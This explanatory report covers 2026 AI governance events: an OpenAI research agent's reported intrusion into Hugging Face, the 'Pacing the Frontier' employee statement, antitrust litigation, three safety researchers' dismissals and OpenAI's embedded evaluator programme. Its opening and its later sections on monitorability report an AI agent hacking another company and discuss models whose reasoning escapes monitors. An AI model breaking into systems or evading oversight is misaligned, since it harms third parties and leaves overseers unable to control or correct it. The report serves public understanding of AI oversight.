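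Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI traced it to its own tests. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reports that one of Hugging Face's founders had suspected a frontier company because the attacking agent was so sophisticated. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. OpenAI also deactivated the research model, which it said it had never meant to release.

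The breach probably made employees more willing to sign a statement about losing control of AI, but Anthropic had already called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, after disclosing that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of its code. The July signatories did not mention Hugging Face. They were worried about future systems that could improve themselves, whereas the breach involved existing models. The breach was still relevant to their argument, because OpenAI had been slow to notice what its own models had done, and faster progress would leave less time to find and fix such failures.

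### What the signatories asked for

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) based its request on the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. AI systems would then do much of the work of designing and training their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The statement warned of "a real risk" that AI would advance too fast for people to understand or control it.

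For example, suppose a company needs six months to build a new model, and each model halves the time needed to build the next. The company would finish five generations in less than a year, instead of two and a half years at the old pace. Outside experts who need two months to test a model would fall behind by the third generation, which would take six weeks. Progress might not speed up this much, because experiments still take time and computing power is limited. The signatories accepted that it is hard to predict how much progress would speed up.

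"Pacing the Frontier" argued that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. But competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. So it asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development.

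Pacing means controlling how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. It could involve a pause, which would stop the most advanced work for a time, or letting that work continue at a limited speed. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate still much faster than today's. Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI safety researcher who contributed to the term, signed the statement. OpenAI dismissed her that autumn.

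The signatories did not ask any company to slow down in July 2026, or say who should decide when to slow down, what evidence would justify it or how long it should last. Some reporters missed this. ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported that the staff had urged the government to slow AI development. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with help from a third party.

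### What tools for pacing could look like

A governance tool could be an agreed procedure for stopping work. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, describes one with five steps:

1. Developers or others test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. A developer whose model fails the tests pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work.
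4. Experts study the dangerous capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

In the simplest version, companies take part voluntarily and only public pressure makes them comply. A company that expected its rivals to cheat would have little reason to stop, so a stronger agreement would need a way to detect cheating.

Technical tools could help here. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes a pilot system for rechecking computations. In such a system, a developer declares what its chips have done, and an inspector repeats a sample of the work to see whether the results match. The inspector could then tell whether chips that were supposed to be answering customers' questions were training a new model.

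Rechecking works only for chips that the inspector knows about. A government could hide a data centre, so Amodo proposes combining the technology with intelligence, audits and whistleblowers. An employee might be the first to tell outsiders about an undeclared training run, so the whistleblower laws matter for pacing too. Amodo builds this equipment and would benefit from a treaty that required it, but its pilot shows that engineers have begun working on the problem.

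Some measures could begin inside the United States. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond proposed an industry agreement under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, with a narrow exemption from antitrust law. The companies would share safety practices, pay for independent testing and follow a protocol for coordinated delays. Hammond proposed dealing with China only after American companies had solved their own coordination problem. The AI Futures Project, which writes scenarios about AI's future, suggested requiring developers to show that their work is safe, or to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety.

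### Who organised and signed the statement

Two outside groups, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised the statement. Guidelight co-founder Steven Adler is a former OpenAI safety researcher who signed the April 2025 letter against the company's restructuring. Encode, then called Encode Justice, had sponsored SB 1047. OpenAI had resisted both efforts, but Altman told reporters on 29 July that the company had helped shape the wording of this statement.

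The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, 867 named and 267 anonymous, according to a copy of the list saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. A few worked at smaller companies, such as Thinking Machines. The total passed 1,200 the next day, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives it as 1,324 on 2 August. Since most people had signed by launch, the organisers must have collected the names privately and released them together.

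The AI researcher Andrew Trask compared the number of signatures on the evening of 28 July with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Trask's count in his commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

| Employer | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
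| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4% |

LinkedIn is a poor source for the size of a workforce. People describe their own jobs there, so the totals can include contractors and former employees and miss employees without a profile. The figure of 10,219 for Google appears to count only DeepMind's staff, since Google as a whole employs many more people, but the signatories include people from other parts of Google, such as its cloud business. The share of DeepMind's staff who signed is therefore probably below 1.9%.

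These errors are unlikely to account for Anthropic's lead over OpenAI. OpenAI's share would match Anthropic's only if OpenAI had about 3,600 employees, roughly a third of the LinkedIn figure. But as with earlier letters, the percentages do not measure how many employees agreed. Trask also counted signatures on the day the statement was published, when some staff might not have seen it yet.

Mowshowitz observed that senior people signed at a higher rate than the rest. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist; several of Anthropic's founders; and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs his own AI company. These people know a lot about what their companies expect to build, so their signatures are strong evidence that insiders take rapid self-improvement seriously, but they have no special knowledge of whether governments could agree to slow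 it down. Mowshowitz also noted that xAI, which had become part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing.

### When the employer endorses the letter

A company is unlikely to punish an employee for signing a statement its chief executive also signed, so Dario Amodei's signature protected Anthropic's staff better than most whistleblower laws could. OpenAI's endorsement gave its employees similar protection, and 350 of them signed, compared with 15 who had supported SB 1047 against the company's wishes.

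Signatories were also more willing to give their names. About 24% of those who signed by launch day were anonymous, compared with about half in February and six of the thirteen who signed the Right to Warn letter. Some Anthropic employees still withheld their names, although they had little reason to fear their employer. They may have expected to work somewhere less tolerant later.

The statement's content also helped. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had called the Right to Warn letter a serious error because he thought it would encourage employees to disclose confidential information. He signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which did not ask for such a right.

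But the July signatures are weaker evidence of conviction, because signing was safer. OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter risked their jobs, while those who signed in July were agreeing with their company's public position. Some may even have signed to please their managers, though there can't have been much pressure to sign, since roughly nine in ten Anthropic employees did not.

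On the day Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling AI would mean "abandoning our values", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatures of Meta's less senior staff are therefore stronger evidence of personal conviction than those of their counterparts at Anthropic.

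"Pacing the Frontier" was easy for OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse because it didn't require either company to change what it was doing. OpenAI wrote that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research on recursive self-improvement pointed to the need for tools to pace AI development.

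By contrast, Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation described a change that OpenAI could have made on its own. As far as he knew, only about 20 of the company's more than 1,000 researchers were working on how to keep self-improving AI aligned and under control. He wrote that OpenAI would have to move people from less important projects, and that this would not happen unless enough researchers pushed for it "with their voices and feet". If 350 employees had asked OpenAI to move 200 researchers to safety work by September, the company would have had to agree or explain its refusal.

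John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and the first signatory listed, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. This was a personal comment, and the statement did not require it.

Employer support made the statement more useful in Washington. Officials could no longer assume that the companies would fight any attempt at pacing, as OpenAI, Google and Meta had fought SB 1047. A reader of Mowshowitz's commentary who sometimes talks to policymakers wrote that credible public signals make it politically easier for officials to act. Another reader doubted that the statement would work, arguing that staff letters succeed when they put pressure on managers, as in November 2023. This reader added that physicists who opposed nuclear weapons had little political influence, even though physicists had built the weapons.

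Employees can still cite the endorsements later. If OpenAI's staff come to think it is time for pacing, they can remind the company that it said such a time might come. But OpenAI set no conditions for deciding when, so it could answer that the time had not come yet.

### Was the wording too soft?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, called the statement progress but "a far cry from real candor". He objected first to the opening, where the signatories wrote that AI could make the world dramatically better but that this was "not guaranteed". He wrote that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is between 2% and 20% or above 90%. Engineers with similar doubts about a bridge, he argued, would close it rather than begin by promising "dramatically better commutes".

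Soares also thought the signatories had made the problem sound more manageable than it is. A reader might take "emerging risks" to mean the kind of failure that had just happened at OpenAI, while some signatories meant machines that could replace humanity. He saw no reason to think security measures or oversight would contain a superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) once it was improving itself. He would have preferred to say that society may need "the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control".

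Mowshowitz preferred Soares's sentence to the original but defended the decision not to use it, because the word "stop" would have lost many signatories. He thought the organisers had said as much as they could while keeping so many senior people on the list. Someone could sign without believing that extinction was likely, or that the time to slow down had come. He wrote that the phrase "emerging risks" was "maximally ambiguous on purpose". Soares considered the reference to existing work on monitoring model releases an attempt to pretend that the companies had things under control. Mowshowitz thought it was there to present the request to the White House as an extension of current policy.

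The signatories' personal comments support his view that stronger wording would have divided them. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome "around as bad as human extinction or worse" at about 40%, as quoted in Mowshowitz's follow-up, *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban on AI development. But another OpenAI employee, who posts as viemccoy, signed despite opposing a stop and promised to fight a permanent pause. These three could agree on preparing to slow down, but probably not on when to slow down.

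Soares was right that the wording hides how frightened some signatories are. A senator who read only the statement could think that they wanted better security tests and more government oversight. The personal comments on the website partly corrected this, but only 70 of the 1,134 people on the launch-day list had left one. Still, the agreement the organisers got was enough for the narrow question of whether to build the tools. Officials would have learned more about the danger from a more candid statement with 200 signatories, but less about how widely insiders supported preparing for it.

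### Objections to slowing down

Opponents of any slowdown often attacked a proposal that the signatories had not made. Some also feared that an international agreement would lead to tyranny. That concern applies even to preparation, because a system that can detect secret AI training would give governments new powers to monitor computing. Mowshowitz quickly dismissed the fear of tyranny, but the signatories had not explained how they would limit those powers.

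A more common objection involved China. The economist Christian Catalini argued that Chinese companies would have no reason to wait while American ones held back, according to The Next Web. The signatories had already written that countries as well as companies face pressure not to slow down alone, and had asked for an international effort. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with. Catalini's objection would still stand if China refused to join or inspectors could not detect cheating. It is a good argument against slowing down without an agreement, but it gives little reason not to investigate whether an agreement could work.

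Critics also suspected that the leading companies wanted to protect themselves from competitors. A slowdown could preserve their lead, and safety rules often cost small companies proportionally more. But many signatories hold equity that would probably lose value if AI advanced more slowly. The motives behind the statement are hard to judge until someone proposes specific rules. A rule that limited only the largest training runs would burden the leaders most, while a costly licence for every developer would help them.

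Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies didn't need Washington. "It is their company. They could just stop," he wrote. The usual answer is that they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer to slow down together. For example, if its rival slows down, a company might expect to earn $150 billion by racing and $120 billion by slowing down too. If its rival races, it might expect to earn $100 billion by racing and $50 billion by slowing down.

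The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that this answer underestimates the danger. In the same example, add a 30% chance that one company racing causes a catastrophe that wipes out everyone's earnings, and a 70% chance if both race. The expected earnings are then, in billions of dollars:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Company slows down** | 120 | 35 |
| **Company races** | 105 | 30 |

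Slowing down is now better whatever the rival does, provided that the world becomes enough safer when one company stops. If one company racing were nearly as dangerous as two, with a 65% chance of catastrophe, a company that slowed down alone would expect only $17.5 billion, less than the $30 billion it could expect by racing. Irving thought that stopping would also make it easier for others to follow. Mowshowitz was not yet convinced that capabilities research had become too dangerous to continue, but was less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

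OpenAI's decision to pause training after the breach shows that Sinofsky had a point. A company can stop on its own for a while, at least to fix a problem, but it may be much less willing to wait a year while its competitors continue.

### From the statement to the September lawsuit

The Trump administration had argued that international rules on AI would put the United States at a disadvantage against China. According to Axios, Altman said on 29 July that he had talked to White House officials about the need to pace AI, but he did not announce any commitment from them. The voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September included outside evaluation, but it was not the international effort that the statement's signatories had requested.

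Some members of Congress used the statement to support their own proposals. Representative Ted Lieu linked it to a bill for an AI "kill switch". In August Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, demanding that they immediately pause AI development. He told them that their own top scientists had called for "a pause button". The signatories wanted to develop something close to this, but they had not asked for a pause.

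On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the whole industry to cooperate on slowing down. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Their support went beyond the July statement, which had asked for preparation for a slowdown. The statement may have made this easier, since each leader could see that senior people at rival companies shared the concern, but no source shows that it prompted Amodei's essay.

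Six days later, four subscribers to AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. Huamani (2026) reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that they argue the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their money. They say the coordination began to take shape with the July statement and mostly happened on 12 September. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also thinks AI could "kill us all", but he thinks private agreements between AI companies would make this more likely.

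*Pacing the Frontier* is weak evidence of an illegal agreement. The signatories asked the government to act, and American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby the government together. The plaintiffs say they don't oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Most signatories had no power to commit their employers to anything, but Amodei did, and other senior executives had influence over their companies' research. Their signatures made the statement more persuasive to officials but also more useful to lawyers looking for signs of coordination between competitors.

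Geoff Penington, an OpenAI signatory, had warned in July that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues. In his essay, Amodei suggested that the government could mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them. Employees are unlikely to break antitrust law by discussing safety with friends at a rival company, but company lawyers may now be more reluctant to approve a joint letter that mentions slowing down.

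On 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By the end of the month the three companies reportedly planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and to model it on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers. Stan (2026) noted in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the companies had first wanted federal oversight.

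Such a body could begin work sooner than an international one, as Schulman had wanted. But *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg advised President Trump against it. If Meta stayed out, the members would still have to worry about a large competitor that had not agreed to slow down.

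## Autumn 2026: a resignation, three dismissals and a new letter

Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly on 8 September 2026, four days before Dario Amodei published his essay on slowing down. Coxon wrote on X that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. About three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who responded with a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at the company. Much of their dispute with OpenAI was about what employees may tell outside safety groups.

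### What one resignation achieved

Coxon had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years in total, according to AP's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

According to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), he had worked at Anthropic for only four months and gave up his equity by leaving, so most of what he lost was probably future pay. But he said he was leaving the AI industry, so he was not speaking for a new employer.

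Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon under their own names. Evan Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Samuel Marks wrote that human extinction "could happen in the next few years". Their replies made it hard to dismiss Coxon as one unhappy employee. They are good evidence for his claim about what AI developers believe, because insiders can observe this directly, but much weaker evidence that the belief is correct.

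Dozens of members of Congress called for action. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) judged the reaction broader than after earlier statements by OpenAI and Anthropic staff, because it included lawmakers who rarely take a strong part in AI debates. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted a special session. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, proposed a bipartisan select committee. Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it that month, but it had not become law by December.

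Some of the response would have come anyway. Representative Ted Lieu was already promoting his "kill switch" bill. Senator Ted Cruz mentioned legislation he was writing with Majority Leader John Thune, who had said in July that he had been working on it for some time. Congressional leaders showed little urgency. The House had four sitting days left before the November election, and the Speaker planned to use them for a narrow bill on data centres.

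The July statement had more than a thousand signatories, several of them very senior, as well as the support of two companies and a specific request. Coxon had none of these, yet he attracted a wider group of politicians. One reason may be that he wrote alone and could be blunt, whereas the July organisers had chosen mild wording to keep their signatories together. His bluntness also drew criticism from a senior House Democrat, who told Solender, "I think he's wrong", and said that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

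The two efforts are hard to separate because the July signatures had already shown that many insiders shared Coxon's worries. Lawmakers had also read throughout the summer about AI agents that broke into other companies' systems. Unlike the July signatories, Coxon can no longer press his employer from inside.

On 12 September, the day of Amodei's essay, Sam Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Anthropic had already announced a similar programme. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed soon asked the company to keep that promise.

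### The three dismissals

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate how its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation group Apollo Research, had also worked on that investigation. He was trying to get AI companies to agree to keep their models' reasoning open to inspection. Jasmine Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to train or use.

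Korbak, Wang and Balesni emailed their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council, and posted it on X on 8 October. The letter gives their account of events, and each of them also posted a short account on X. The table combines the letter with those posts, which NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) quotes at length.

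| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, according to the researcher | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow rules that OpenAI was still developing. |
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations | He never shared the company's intellectual property, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents. |
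| Wang | She had accessed an executive's email | She had permission, for recruiting, and later asked the IT department to end it. She opened one sensitive email by accident and reported it within minutes. |

Korbak added that OpenAI gave him its reason only verbally and didn't specify what he had said or when. A security guard took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI rejected this account. On 9 October it said that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers* (2026). In the same statement, quoted in Chan's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with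 an outside evaluator. It also shared an internal memo in which a research leader it did not name wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

According to Constantin, twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October that OpenAI had reportedly dismissed the three after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. Redwood is a safety group whose researchers had examined OpenAI's records alongside researchers from METR.

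### What is established and what is disputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three at about the same time, that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, or that the company had invited METR and Redwood to look at its records. Wang acknowledges opening an email she should not have seen. OpenAI has not published the evidence behind its decision.

OpenAI and the three dismissed employees disagree about whether confidential information reached outsiders, whether the rules were clear, and whether OpenAI gave its real reasons for the dismissals. The three say they never shared confidential information outside the company, and Balesni called the dismissals "pretextual".

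OpenAI and the three could both be partly right about how clear the rules were. OpenAI may have had a clear general policy on confidential information but not worked out how it applied to an evaluator it had just let in. The three wrote that the investigation "was without precedent" and that policies "were being developed in real time". Their account is plausible, since few companies have had to explain to outsiders how their AI agents attacked another firm.

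The disappearing messages are weak evidence either way. Using them is a sensible precaution when discussing a security failure, because they protect the conversation if someone loses a phone or has it stolen. But they also destroy the record, so it would be hard for OpenAI to prove from such a chat that an employee had leaked something, or for the employee to prove that he hadn't.

It looks suspicious that the company found different faults in three people who worked on safety and had co-written a paper on monitoring AI models. But an investigation that starts with one person's messages often moves on to close collaborators and may turn up unrelated violations. A leak inquiry would fit this pattern. On 1 September The Information had published an article about a technique in OpenAI's Astra model that could make the model harder to monitor. The three denied being the source and pointed out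 that the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumours about a leaked memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

OpenAI may have had legal or privacy reasons for giving no details about former employees. But without details, outsiders have to take its word for the violations, while the researchers have at least given specific accounts that the company could contradict.

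### What the letter asked for

The three recommended that OpenAI embed outside auditors, as Altman had promised. They feared the company would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors "much more limited access and scope".

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had made the case for such access on 29 September, about the time of the dismissals. Outsiders have usually tested finished models shortly before release. The Hugging Face breach happened much earlier in development, so a test of the finished model could not have prevented it. A company may also use a dangerous model internally for months before releasing it, and the risk depends partly on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Outsiders who can only question the finished model can't see that internal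 use or those procedures.

They also asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning in words before they act. A person or another AI system can read this "chain of thought" and may notice, for example, that an agent is planning to steal a password. Constantin reported that on the day of the House Democrats' letter, OpenAI announced that its new monitors, tested on a replay of the Hugging Face breach, had flagged it more than 30 hours ahead. If a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read, monitors that rely on the written reasoning will miss more.

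The three wrote that monitorability was already getting worse, and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calling it "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction". They wanted OpenAI and other frontier companies to forgo developments that would reduce it further, as long as safety depends on it. A company might then have to give up a more capable or cheaper design while a rival adopted it, which is why Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies. *Pacing the Frontier*, which by the letter's count 394 OpenAI employees had signed, did not ask OpenAI itself to make as large a sacrifice.

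Finally, they asked OpenAI to reaffirm publicly that staff may raise concerns inside and outside the company, and to "set out clearly how employees may work with external safety organizations". This request was the closest to their own case. They wrote that if conduct that was normal last month is now grounds for dismissal, everyone at OpenAI "is left guessing where the line is".

In the memo OpenAI gave to NPR, the research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. The company publicly agreed too and said it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. It could easily agree in such general terms, because doing so did not require it to accept the researchers' account of their dismissals or set a date for any change. Still, the statements gave remaining staff and members of Congress something to compare with what the company did next.

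### The case under the Right to Warn principles

If the researchers' account is right, Korbak and Balesni lost their jobs for discussing safety with independent experts without revealing company secrets. The Right to Warn signatories had asked companies to allow this as part of a "culture of open criticism". Their principle doesn't fit Korbak's case perfectly, because it is about employees raising concerns and he says he was carrying out an assignment. Wang says she disclosed nothing to anyone, so the principle would help her only if the email was an excuse for punishing her views.

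The signatories' other requests matter less here. An anonymous reporting channel would not have helped people whose work required them to talk to METR openly. Freedom to publish confidential information after other processes fail is irrelevant if the three never disclosed any. A promise not to take vested equity as punishment for criticism would not have prevented a dismissal.

If OpenAI's account is right, the answer depends on what the three shared. No principle protects an employee who privately gives a trade secret to a friend at a safety group before trying other channels. But OpenAI's phrase, "sensitive information", covers much more than trade secrets. Suppose an employee told an evaluator that the company's monitors checked only 60% of what its agents did. Most companies would consider that figure sensitive, but a competitor could not build anything with it. OpenAI could truthfully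 call the disclosure a breach of policy, and the Right to Warn signatories could still argue that it should have been allowed.

OpenAI could have avoided much of this uncertainty by writing a page of rules before METR arrived, covering:

- which people at METR and Redwood could receive information, and from whom;
- what material staff could share, and who had to check it first;
- which messaging service to use, and whether it had to keep a record;
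- whom to ask in a doubtful case, and how quickly that person had to answer.

Such rules would probably have settled Korbak's case. If they required a service that kept records, using disappearing messages would have been a violation whatever the messages contained, and if they allowed Signal, OpenAI would have needed evidence of something worse than using it. Balesni relied on his understanding that senior people at OpenAI supported his work with other companies, so he would have needed a written mandate for it. Wang's case needed no new policy, because the IT department's records should show whether and when she asked for her access to be removed.

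The company's motive would be unclear even with perfect rules, because an employer can enforce a clear rule only against people it finds troublesome. To detect selective enforcement, an investigator would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the rule.

### The inquiry from Congress

In their letter, the House Democrats asked eleven sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November. They asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups or oversight bodies. The answer to that could help show whether OpenAI enforced its rules selectively. The Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers", but Korbak and Balesni say they were doing authorised work, not reporting wrongdoing.

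That distinction could also matter in court, because California's SB 53 does not protect reports to outside evaluators. The researchers would have a stronger claim if they had also reported a serious danger to their managers and could show that the report contributed to their dismissal. Coverage of the dispute mentions no lawsuit by any of them.

### The embedded assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The researchers' worst fear had been that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its relationship with METR, but METR was one of the four. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the projects. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the others.

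| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish findings |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run; a second project on monitoring is provisionally agreed |
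| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks on site |

The assessors can see some of the internal material that OpenAI's researchers use, including unfinished models, source code and monitoring systems, which is much more than outsiders used to get. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but argued that the programme fell short of the access Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge.

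The sharpest criticism concerned contact with staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told Huo Jingnan for NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "the assessors have very narrow scopes to their access". Von Arx said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves in advance which employees its assessors may talk to. If anyone else approaches the assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors may ask to talk to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

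For example, an engineer who is not on the approved list might discover that the monitors were switched off during part of a training run. If she writes to Apollo's team, they have to involve OpenAI before discussing it with her. OpenAI then knows that somebody has approached the assessors, and probably who, so writing to them is no more confidential than going to her manager.

An approved colleague could tell Apollo the same thing directly. But Apollo may publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from the monitoring records. This rule reduces the risk of publishing misunderstandings or gossip. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may also ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding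 is unfavourable. Readers would therefore know that something was missing, but not necessarily what.

These terms partly meet the request for clear rules. An approved employee now knows she may talk to Apollo, which is more certainty than Korbak says he had with METR. But the three had asked for clear rules as part of an open culture in which researchers could work closely with outside groups, and OpenAI has made the rules for these projects clearer partly by restricting who may talk.

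### Is there a chilling effect?

A chilling effect occurs when people keep quiet about things they are allowed to say because they fear punishment. The three claimed that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Wang wrote that staff were hearing vague rumours meant to discredit them, and that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups "could be next". The three knew many people at OpenAI and may well have heard this directly. But they did not name any frightened colleagues, perhaps to protect them, and had an obvious interest in showing that the dismissals did wider harm.

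Some employees are probably also afraid. An employee who believes that OpenAI searched her colleagues' phones and dismissed one of them over conversations that were part of his job would probably hesitate to message a friend at METR. She might hesitate even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, because the company has not said publicly what the three did wrong, and the rumours they describe suggest that many employees don't know either.

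The evidence against a chilling effect comes mainly from OpenAI. The research leader denied in the memo that the company dismisses people for raising concerns, and the November agreements show that official work with outside safety groups continued. Neither shows whether individual employees have become more cautious. Engineers could stop answering METR's informal questions even if their company signs a contract with it.

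Wang called on employees to "take a stand now". No joint letter from the remaining staff appears in the coverage of the dispute. In November 2023, by contrast, almost the whole company signed a letter within days to bring Altman back. Fear, agreement with OpenAI's decision or uncertainty about the facts could explain the silence. Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back, but no similar reason to defend the three researchers.

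Comparing how many concerns employees raised before and after October, both internally and with outside groups, would give better evidence, as would an anonymous survey run by someone outside the company. The assessors may provide some of this evidence. If Apollo reports that approved employees spoke freely and that OpenAI confirmed most of what they said, the fear was probably limited. The three researchers' warning would look much stronger if few people would talk or if OpenAI often refused to confirm their statements.
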